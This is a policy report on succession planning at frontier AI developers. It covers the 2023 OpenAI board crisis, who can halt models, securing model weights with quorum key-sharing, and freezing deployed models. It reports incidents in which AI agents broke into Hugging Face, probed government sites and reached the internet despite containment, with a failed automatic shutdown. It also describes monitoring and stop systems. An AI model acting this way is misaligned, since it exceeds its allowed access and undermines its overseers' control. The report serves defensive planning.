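### OpenAI from Friday to Tuesday

Three years earlier, OpenAI's board had made a similar retreat in five days. In November 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled the company. Its members were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Nobody could outvote the board, because the nonprofit had no shareholders.

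On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman on a video call. They publicly accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, having told her the night before. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the dismissal shortly before the announcement. They also removed Brockman as chair. He resigned that evening, and three senior researchers resigned soon after.

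On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that Altman's dismissal had not resulted from wrongdoing or from any problem with safety, security or finances. He attributed it to a breakdown in communication. This made the board's decision harder to defend, because it ruled out several possible reasons without telling the staff anything specific that Altman had done. Investors and senior executives pressed the directors to resign and bring him back.

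Altman went back to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return as chief executive, which Murati supported. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Most employees had never met him. A few hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

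By Monday evening more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, at first without a board seat. D'Angelo stayed as a director. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. The other directors who had voted against Altman left. A law firm's review later found that the old board had acted within its legal powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024.

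### Why a board with full legal power lost

The directors could dismiss a chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for his replacement. An employee who signed the letter risked punishment if it failed. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk, because she would have a job with the same colleagues either way. Even someone who expected the letter to fail could then sign it with little risk.

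Each employee who signed the letter also made it safer for the next to sign. The letter led employees to expect that their colleagues would follow the man the board had removed, and a succession rule usually creates that kind of shared expectation. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that sale was now in doubt.

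The board had also misjudged its own staff. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had not expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but had not expected them to feel strongly about it either. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, relying heavily on material from Murati. He thought the process was rushed because the directors lacked experience.

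The directors planned the dismissal in secret because, as Toner said in 2024, they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. That fear was reasonable, but the secrecy prevented them from testing whether the senior staff would support them. Murati had supplied some of the evidence against Altman, yet she did not support the dismissal once it happened. The directors seem to have mistaken her complaints about him for a willingness to replace him.

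The force of the mass resignation threat also depended on how much the directors wanted the company to survive. OpenAI's charter committed it to benefiting humanity, and when executives warned Toner that the company might collapse, she replied that this could be consistent with its mission. A board that fully accepted that view could have let the staff leave. But most of them would then have continued the same work at Microsoft, which already had extensive rights to OpenAI's models, without a nonprofit overseeing them. The directors would have lost the company without slowing the research they worried about.

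A succession plan would have prevented some of these mistakes. The board could have chosen an interim leader who knew the reasons for the dismissal and had promised to stay. It could have given the staff a fuller explanation on the first day and called Nadella early enough to ask him not to hire the people who left. OpenAI probably would not then have had three chief executives in three days, and Altman might have had to accept stricter conditions for his return.

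It is less likely that Altman would have stayed away. Nvidia had a steady interim leader, a chair who spoke for a united board, and no mass departure of staff, yet Huang was back within two weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Huang had resigned and the US government intervened for him, but both men were alive, popular and eager to return. If Altman had died that Friday, Murati's appointment would very likely have held, since the employees would have had nobody else to rally around. Emergency plans are most reliable for deaths and illnesses. A board that intends to dismiss a popular leader also needs to win over some of that leader's staff before it acts.

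### Who approves a release or orders a halt

During those five days in 2023, whoever was chief executive on the day would have been responsible for any urgent safety decision at OpenAI. Developers have since written down in more detail who makes such decisions. All 12 safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 included accountability provisions, but only six set conditions for halting both the development and deployment of a model.

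The table shows who made the final decision at five developers under the policies in force at that time. Companies revise these policies often, and Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, so a planner should check the current text.

| Developer | Who decided | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None named |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone he designated, with a board committee able to overrule them | The designated person, whom the policy did not name |
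| Google DeepMind | Internal councils on safety and compliance | The other members of each council |
| Meta | Senior leaders, after a central review | None named |
| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | None named |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, makes sure the company follows its safety policy. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, took over the role in 2024. Because two people decide together, one can catch the other's mistakes. But if one dies, the other must either wait for a replacement or decide alone. Waiting is safer than deciding alone when the decision is about a release, but more dangerous when it is about a halt.

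A better rule would require every approval on the list for a release, so that a vacancy delays it, but let any one of the same people order a temporary halt. Anthropic promised in its policy to prepare and practise emergency procedures, such as restricting access to a model with a serious vulnerability. The practice exercises should include one in which the chief executive cannot be reached.

OpenAI's policy came closest to naming a substitute, but it left the choice to the chief executive. If he dies, the arrangement works well enough, because the designated person presumably keeps the company's authority until the board withdraws it. If the board dismisses him, the directors may not trust his choice. They would have to cancel the designation in the same resolution that removed him, or two people could plausibly claim authority to approve a release.

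Google DeepMind's councils are the least vulnerable to a single death, because a committee can decide without one member if its rules allow. But a committee is slower to assemble at night, and each member may expect another to call the meeting. A council should therefore have a duty officer who can order a halt until it meets.

None of the five policies lists deputies in order of succession, as an emergency plan for a chief executive does, and the law does not clearly require such a list. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define who is responsible for managing serious risks. A company could satisfy both and still have no one to sign a halt order if the responsible officer had just resigned.

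### OpenAI's departures in 2026 and the idea of an AI successor

Senior people left OpenAI between January and April 2026. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, left in January, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. In April, Kevin Weil, who ran its science work, and Bill Peebles, who headed its video model Sora, left within a day of each other.

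That April, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products and business as its second most senior executive, announced that she would take several weeks of medical leave. Brockman took charge of products, and several other executives divided the business side among them. At the same time, Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to a new role, and the chief marketing officer stepped down for health reasons. The company could say at once who would do each job. But three of the people a board might have considered for an interim role had changed position or become unavailable in the same week, so reviewing the list once a year may not be enough.

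Vacancies below the chief executive can affect safety decisions just as much. In December 2025 Altman advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the testing of models for dangerous abilities, and he filled the post in February. The chief executive could legally approve a release during such a vacancy, but with less expert advice.

Altman said on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast in November 2025 that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive. *Forbes* reported in February 2026 that his succession plan was to hand the company to an AI model. He appears to mean this as a goal for when models are good enough, and OpenAI has announced no date or procedure for it.

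Delaware law requires directors to be human beings, so a board of people would still have to appoint an AI chief executive and could remove it. The directors could give the AI wide powers to manage the company, but the people running its computers could change its instructions or switch it off. In a crisis, staff would need to know whose approval those actions required. An AI chief executive would also be a poor choice to decide whether to halt a dangerous model if that model was itself or a closely related one. The developer would still need a list of human deputies with the power to stop the AI chief executive.

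## Keeping custody of the weights when the people in charge change

A board can replace a chief executive in an evening, but its vote does not change who can copy the company's model weights. Engineers' accounts still work, and cloud partners still have their copies. To keep the weights under the control of its lawful leadership, a developer has to find every copy and decide in advance who must approve copying or moving one.

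### Finding every copy

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point, sorts defences into five levels, from stopping amateurs to resisting the most capable states. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees. A developer at that level keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people must approve each new copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND would allow no more than 20 people to make copies.

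A company that has not reached this level may not know how many copies it has. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. One forgotten copy can defeat the protection around the others, so the inventory has to cover every place copies accumulate.

| Location | Why a copy is there | What the inventory should record |
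|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Engineers save the weights at intervals in case of a crash | Every saved version, including unfinished ones |
| Serving machines | Each installation needs the full weights | The owner of the data centre, and whether files stay on disk after a shutdown |
| Backups | The company may need to recover from a fire or a mistaken deletion | Where the decryption key is and who can use it |
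| Cloud partners | They sell access to the model | Whose instructions the partner accepts |
| Outside evaluators | They test the model for dangerous abilities | Whether they have the files or only remote access |
| Governments | Officials use the model on classified networks | Which employees have the clearance to check the copy |

The inventory also has to include unreleased models and compressed versions. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed it had developed but not released a model more capable than Mythos 5. Engineers can often compress a model to a quarter of its size by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16, and RAND notes that such versions still perform decently.

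Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 gives something close to a partial inventory by listing where customers could use each kind of Claude model, whether directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft's Azure. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users need a security clearance, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did with it. After a leadership collapse, a new chief executive without a clearance would probably have to rely on what other people said about those copies.

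Evaluators are harder to classify because they can run a model through a remote connection without ever receiving the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, Claude models were run without their usual safeguards against hacking, both in an outside company's test environment and by the UK AI Security Institute. A tester with remote access to such a model can use it for as long as the connection lasts, so a planner should record when the connection expires and who can close it.

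Models have leaked before from copies held outside the company, so the leakers did not have to break into the developer's own computers. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023 Meta gave its Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody posted it online within days. In early 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

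### Licences and possession

A licence is legal permission to use a model, while possession means having a copy of the weights. A partner with a licence but no copy needs the developer's help to run the model, whereas a partner with a copy but no licence could run it immediately, though doing so would probably breach its contract.

Microsoft has a licence for OpenAI's models and has had at least some of their weights. In a 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said it had shared unreleased weights with Microsoft. According to Microsoft (2025), a new agreement the two companies signed in October 2025 gives it rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most work. These rights cover the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the models.

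Microsoft has a shorter licence for models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. It ends in 2030, or earlier if a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI. In a succession dispute, people might argue over whether an unreleased model was meant for customers, because that could determine how long Microsoft may use it.

The companies amended the agreement in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud, according to Microsoft (2026). OpenAI had already arranged to run services on Google's computers and made AWS the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports. These deals make OpenAI less dependent on one partner but probably put its weights in more places.

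If OpenAI's leadership collapsed, Microsoft could presumably keep running the released models it already had, whoever took over, which would benefit customers. But if the new leaders wanted to withdraw a model on safety grounds, Microsoft might have the right to keep using it. That would depend on the full contract, which is private.

Amazon's position with Claude is different. It possesses the weights, because the model runs in an AWS account that Anthropic cannot enter, but it presumably may use them only to serve customers. Older AWS documentation, quoted in AWS re:Post's *Is there any documentation on how AWS Bedrock can be HIPAA eligible*, calls the account an escrow account, to which the developer uploads its models. An escrow agent is usually a neutral party that holds something until agreed conditions are met, but Amazon is not neutral, since it has invested billions of dollars in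 Anthropic.

Less is public about who holds the Claude weights behind the services that Google and Microsoft sell. A cloud company can run a model on its own machines or pass each request to servers that the developer controls. Customers may notice no difference, but a planner needs to know which arrangement is in use, because the cloud company has a copy of the weights only in the first.

Each partner's contract should name the people who can order it to copy, return or delete the weights, and their deputies. It should also say what the partner does if two of them disagree. A sensible default is to refuse all copying and deletion until a court or an agreed arbitrator decides, because a deletion cannot be undone if that copy was the last one, and nobody can reliably recall an extra copy.

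### What developers report about insiders

Most developers promise to protect their weights from theft. In December 2025, METR compared 12 safety policies and found such measures in all except the one from Naver, a South Korean company. Anthropic has published the most relevant details. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections*, from May 2025, described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

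By February 2026, a second employee had to approve any request for access to the weights. Staff with special privileges had to log in again every hour, from company-approved devices and networks. These rules would prevent a dismissed executive whose password still worked from using it at home.

They would help much less against people who still work there. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic revised its safety policy to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must stop. The *Risk Report* defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Those are the people whom a rival faction would try to recruit. (RAND's Level 3, despite the similar name, does cover insiders.)

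Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and names RAND's Level 4 as the standard, Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic itself had not met that standard in February. Its next risk report, in August, changed the section on weight security because of AI's growing hacking abilities, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

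Requiring a second approver stops a lone thief but does little when most of the staff are on the same side. In 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees backed Sam Altman, so two approvers picked at random would both have been on his side about 83% of the time.

RAND proposes other controls that work even if many employees collude. One is to let researchers run any code on the weights but limit each researcher to one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need 130 years to extract a 1.56-terabyte model such as Kimi K3. Fifty people would still need two and a half years, and a dispute would be mostly over long before then. Part of the model might be useful on its own, so RAND advises setting the limit with a large margin.

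Level 4 also requires a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the software that guards the weights and making it, so that colleagues have time to see the change and object. A faction that took over the company would therefore have to wait at least a day before removing the protections. RAND recommends that staff know whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official. Otherwise, an employee who saw the chief executive copying the weights might report it to the chief executive's deputy.

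### Dividing a key among several people

In a quorum scheme, an action requires a set number of key holders, for example three of five. The company usually encrypts the weights and divides the decryption key among the holders. It does not need to divide the weights themselves, because the encrypted file is useless without the key. The key is tiny compared with the weights, at 32 bytes for the 256-bit keys that RAND recommends.

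The company can divide the key among five holders using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It chooses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a point representing the key, and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Because it takes three points to determine a parabola, any three holders can recover the key together. Cutting the key into five pieces would be worse, because all five holders would have to be present and each piece would reveal part of the key.

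Suppose the key is 7. The company picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².

It then calculates f(1) to f(5), dividing each result by 11 and keeping only the remainder. (The divisor has to be a prime number larger than both the key and the number of holders.)

| Holder | f(x) | Share (remainder after dividing by 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 21 | 10 |
| 3 | 34 | 1 |
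| 4 | 51 | 7 |
| 5 | 72 | 6 |

The company now destroys the formula. Any three holders can work out the key from their shares. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the rule is f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which is true of every parabola. Their shares give

3 × 1 − 3 × 10 + 1 = −26,

and adding 33, a multiple of 11, gives 7. Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. Holders 2, 4 and 5, for instance, use 7, 6 and 10:

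7 × 10 + 6 × 7 + 10 × 6 = 172,

which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11.

Two holders who combine their shares learn nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 2, for example, can work out only that the key is the third share minus 27, or equivalently plus 6, modulo 11. The third share could be anything from 0 to 10, and each value gives a different key, so all 11 keys remain equally likely. The two holders could still guess correctly one time in 11, but a real key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

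One weakness is that the three holders have to combine their shares on a computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep the whole key. Companies can avoid this with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and uses it only after enough holders have approved. The device can also apply different rules to different actions, such as requiring three approvals to restore a backup in the company's own data centre but four to send a copy elsewhere.

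### Choosing the number of holders

Two kinds of failure pull in opposite directions. The company may be unable to reach enough holders, or an attacker may steal, buy or extort enough shares. Suppose that each holder is unreachable with probability 0.1 and compromised with probability 0.05, independently of the others. A three-of-five scheme then works if at least three can be reached, which has probability

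10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.

The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough holders can act | Chance that enough are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.00003% |
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.02% |

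Giving the key to a single holder is a bad choice, because any three of five holders are easier to reach and much harder to corrupt. Requiring all five is extremely secure, but the company would be unable to use its own key 40% of the time. Requiring any four of seven is more secure than three of five and makes the key available more often, but the company would have to find and vet two more trustworthy people.

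Holders can also lose their shares permanently. If three of the five die without leaving a record of theirs, the remaining two can never rebuild the key. RAND's Level 5 deliberately provides no other way in, because a thief could use any recovery route. A planner can accept that rule for one copy of the weights but not for every copy, because an accident could then destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Each holder could instead leave a sealed copy of their share with a personal lawyer, which would make permanent loss less likely but theft slightly more likely.

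The company should use the quorum only for rare actions, such as restoring an archive, sending weights to a new partner, publishing them or replacing a key holder. Serving machines restart too often to assemble three people each time.

### When the holders fail together

The figures in the table are too optimistic because key holders in one company, like the deputies on an emergency list, share flights, employers and loyalties. If one event, such as a flight to the same conference, has a 2% chance of making three of the five holders unreachable, the chance that a three-of-five scheme fails rises from 0.9% to 2.8%. A company can reduce this risk by never letting more than two holders travel together.

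ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, divides access to the key that vouches for the address system among volunteers around the world, who meet regularly to use it. In April 2020 the pandemic kept many of them from travelling to form a quorum, so several sent their physical keys to ICANN's staff. The meeting went ahead, but ICANN now held credentials that the scheme had deliberately spread among different people.

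A common employer can also make a quorum too easy to assemble. Suppose three of the five holders work for the developer, and there is a 2% chance that a new boss pressures all three into approving an improper copy. The chance that enough holders are compromised rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%, roughly 18 times as high. So no more than two of the five holders should work for the same employer. The other three could be an independent director, a trustee of the company's mission guardian, and an outside law firm.

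In a factional split, the holders are all reachable and honest but disagree about who is in charge. If all five take sides, one faction will have at least three holders, so a three-of-five scheme gives that faction the key whether or not it is legally in charge. Under a four-of-five scheme, neither faction can decrypt the weights if the holders split three to two, which would happen 62.5% of the time if each chose a side by tossing a coin. A two-of-five scheme would be worst, because in the same split both factions could decrypt the weights and leave with a working copy.

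Any scheme should therefore require more than half the holders. How much higher to set the threshold depends on how much harm a deadlock would do. Encrypted weights remain usable in storage, so a company can usually wait for a court before it sends a copy to anyone. It may not be able to wait to restore a backup after an attack. A higher threshold also lets fewer holders block access. In a four-of-five scheme, any two can do so, and two angry holders could refuse to cooperate until the company met their demands.

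The holders also need a common rule for deciding whose request is lawful, because otherwise the five key holders would end up choosing the chief executive. They could agree to act only on a board resolution certified by the company secretary and, if anyone disputes it, only on a court order.

When the company replaces a holder, it has to create a new key, encrypt the weights again and destroy every copy that the old key can open, including the backups. Deleting the holder's account is not enough, because three former holders who kept their old shares could still rebuild the old key years later. If the company dismisses a holder during a dispute, it should complete these steps within days.

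### What the keys cannot control

Withholding the key to the stored weights does not stop a model that is already running. A serving machine decrypts the weights into its memory when it starts, and it does not need the key again until it restarts. If all five key holders refused to cooperate, customers could keep using the model, and stopping it would require operational control. Ukraine had the reverse problem in 1992, when it had missiles on its soil but no codes to launch them.

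People who administer the machines may also be able to read decrypted weights from memory, or change the software so that it no longer requires approval. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing as a defence. With this technique, a protected part of the chip decrypts the weights and runs only code that auditors have approved, so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. In 2024 it was not yet ready for large-scale use on AI chips, and the versions then available did not protect against physical tampering with the hardware.

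A quorum also cannot protect what employees remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the know-how behind a model is simple enough to pass on in a brief conversation. A faction that left without the weights could use that know-how to train a competing model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, custody of them no longer matters, because anyone can download them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on servers it controlled, and went back to the previous version after the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could take down the official page, but existing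 copies would keep working.

New leaders at a company that publishes its models, such as Moonshot or Mistral, control only the models it has not yet released. A faction that expects to lose could publish the weights of a secret model out of spite or principle, and no later court order could undo the release. Publication should need at least as many approvals as any other transfer, and an interim leader should not be able to order it.

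## Keeping, freezing or withdrawing deployed models during a transition

Locking away the stored weights does not affect the models customers are already using. Until a permanent leader takes over, the people left in charge can keep those models running unchanged, freeze new releases and training, restrict the riskiest uses, or withdraw a model. *Deployment corrections* (2023), an incident response framework for frontier AI, explores contingency plans for dangerous models already released. A leadership collapse may make the company less able to look after a model, even if the model is as safe as before.

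### The four choices

| Choice | Who is harmed | Staff and computing power needed | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Victims of any misuse that a weakened staff misses | The full normal operation | The company can switch to another choice at any time, but cannot undo harm done meanwhile |
| Freeze releases and training | People waiting for a better model, and the company if competitors carry on | The normal operation for customers, plus idle training chips that still cost money | Days or weeks to restart, and an interrupted training run may be lost |
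| Restrict risky uses | Honest users of the blocked functions | Engineers who can adjust the filters, and some computing power for extra checks | Usually hours |
| Withdraw the model | Everyone who relies on it | Few people to switch it off, many more to bring it back | The model can return if the weights survive, but some customers may not |

A company can keep its current models running while freezing new releases. This would probably do the least harm if the leader died suddenly but the staff were still at work. Customers would keep the models they already used, and the new leader would have time to study the safety evidence before approving a release.

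Restricting deployed models is safer after a mass departure, because the people who used to catch misuse may have left. Suppose a developer wants two people watching for misuse at all times. This takes 336 hours of work a week, or nine people working 40 hours each. If five resign, the remaining four can cover only 160 hours, which is not enough to keep even one person on watch at all times. A succession plan could set a minimum number of monitoring staff in advance and require tighter restrictions whenever staffing falls below it.

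The developer might switch off a function such as running code, serve only customers whose identity it has checked, or stop accepting new customers. According to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because heavy use of its Astra model had strained its computers and it wanted to keep capacity for existing subscribers. A developer short of staff could do the same to stop its workload from growing.

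Withdrawal affects the most people, and even a planned one can go badly. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* recounts how OpenAI retired GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then quickly brought it back after a public outcry. Those customers could use the newer model instead, but in an emergency there might be no replacement. Companies that use a model to find flaws in their own software would lose it while attackers kept their tools. A developer can reduce the disruption by sending requests to an older, safer model, as Anthropic does with dangerous requests to Fable 5.

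### What it takes to change nothing

A deployed model needs constant maintenance, even when the model itself isn't changing. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers released updated versions, but a company whose interim leader had forbidden all software changes that month could not have installed them.

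AI gives defenders less time to install security updates. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October, warns that attackers can use AI to steal passwords, exploit vulnerabilities and speed up their attacks. Any freeze on deployed models should therefore exempt security updates, and the succession plan should name the engineers who may install them without further approval.

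People also keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, so somebody has to update the classifiers, close abusive accounts and respond to the police. Legal deadlines still apply during a transition. California's Senate Bill 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger to life.

The machines that run the models need maintenance. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, says it checks every machine continuously and replaces failing ones automatically, with its engineers supervising. A developer that rents all its computers can leave much of this work to its suppliers, as long as it keeps paying them. In a job advertisement, OpenAI describes getting computing capacity from cloud companies, data centre landlords and other outside operators.

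Hyperstack's price for the older H100 chips works out at $2 per chip per hour, so a developer renting 100,000 of them would owe $4.8 million a day. Suppliers would probably tolerate a short delay, but the company's bank might refuse large payments if the only two people authorised to approve them had died or resigned. A board can prevent this by authorising several deputies to pay existing bills up to a fixed limit. Someone also has to renew internet domain names and the security certificates for the company's websites, or customers could lose access to a model that still works.

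### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. The pauses show how much effort a halt takes even when a company's leadership is in place, as OpenAI's was both times.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security test. OpenAI immediately stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on the latest models it meant to release. By August 7, it had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy.

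The disruption lasted longer than two weeks. When OpenAI announced the pause on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI reviewed jobs one by one and moved safety research first. An interim leader who orders a freeze should do the same, because stopping everything would also stop the research needed to decide when to restart.

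Customers kept their access during the pause. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that work on customer products continued, and that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development because of safety concerns. Experts told Forlini's publication that the computing power for investigating the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI told The Register it would not pass this cost on to customers.

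OpenAI's September pause followed an incident on Sunday, September 20, when a research model gained limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the job ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The following Friday, OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools.

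OpenAI used the pause to test its defences with teams of AI agents and fix the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1 and let staff use its most advanced models again, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI did not resume training the model involved in the incident and planned to start a fresh run instead, so a company can permanently lose work because of a freeze.

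OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The two announced pauses took up at least a fifth of the days from July to September. A leadership collapse on a random day in those months would have had about the same chance of happening during a pause, and the interim leader's first decision might have been whether to restart.

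Experienced leaders can disagree about whether to pause a model. In mid-August Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September Anthropic had paused some training too, Fortune (2026) reported. An interim leader with a few days' experience should not have to make that decision alone.

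OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A new leader could check such documents against the current state of the system. They would be less useful if their writers had left and nobody else could answer questions about them.

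### Who could order a stop

OpenAI did not name the person who ordered the August pause. Sam Altman defended it in public, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards but the company's leadership decides, so the leadership probably gave the order.

Axios reported that several other people who might have advised on the pause had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. OpenAI could evidently pause without them. But Altman and Pachocki were both still at work, so we can infer little about what would happen if those two were gone.

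OpenAI's August procedure for pausing a single research job does not depend on an executive. A serious alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the job if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The procedure could therefore work during a leadership collapse, as long as some of those people answered the alert.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to carry out the decision. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job running a model on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job. The system is one of the safeguards in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

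Most of the delay now comes before the order. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and gave staff another 30 minutes to investigate. If both steps took the full time, the 35 seconds after the order would be about 1% of the total. A company without an officer on duty could easily lose more time finding someone to make the decision than it had saved by building the switch.

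Control Room also stops models if the system itself breaks down. This is sensible for research, where a false stop wastes some computing time. It would be more dangerous for a model that hospitals or emergency services use, because one technical fault or angry administrator could cut them all off. Models that serve customers need a separate stop procedure, including instructions for the cloud partners that run copies of them.

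If two leaders are in dispute, staff could stop a research job at either one's request but restart it only when both agree. Neither leader would then gain much by ordering the engineers to ignore the other. For customer services, the same rule would let either leader gain leverage by threatening to cut off the public, so there it should cover only short restrictions on dangerous functions. Staff also need a written promise that the company will not punish them for a stop ordered in good faith, since a new leader might otherwise blame the duty officer for a false alarm.

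### Keeping retired models

Developers regularly withdraw old models for ordinary reasons. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Storing only the weights is far cheaper. At a typical cloud storage price of about two cents per gigabyte a month, the 1.56-terabyte Kimi K3 would cost roughly $31 a month to store, compared with about $46,000 to run one installation at Hyperstack's price.

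On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". One reason was that models might have interests that deserve protection. The promise also helps with succession, because an interim leader who deleted old models to save money or remove evidence would break it. It does not oblige Anthropic to keep those models available to customers.

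Haggstrom objects that the promise could be dangerous. If Anthropic discovered that a released model was extremely good at designing biological weapons, he thinks the company should break its promise, because thieves might steal the stored weights or another AI system might copy them out. A reader of his post suggested keeping such a model offline in a maximum-security facility for study, with a fixed date for deleting it.

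*Model weight preservation*, an essay on the same commitment, supports a general norm against irreversible actions but agrees that the promise may need exceptions. A succession plan can address both concerns by ruling out deletion while the leadership is in doubt and letting a permanent leader later delete a dangerous model on expert advice and with the board's approval. Waiting three days to delete an encrypted, offline copy adds little to the risk of theft.

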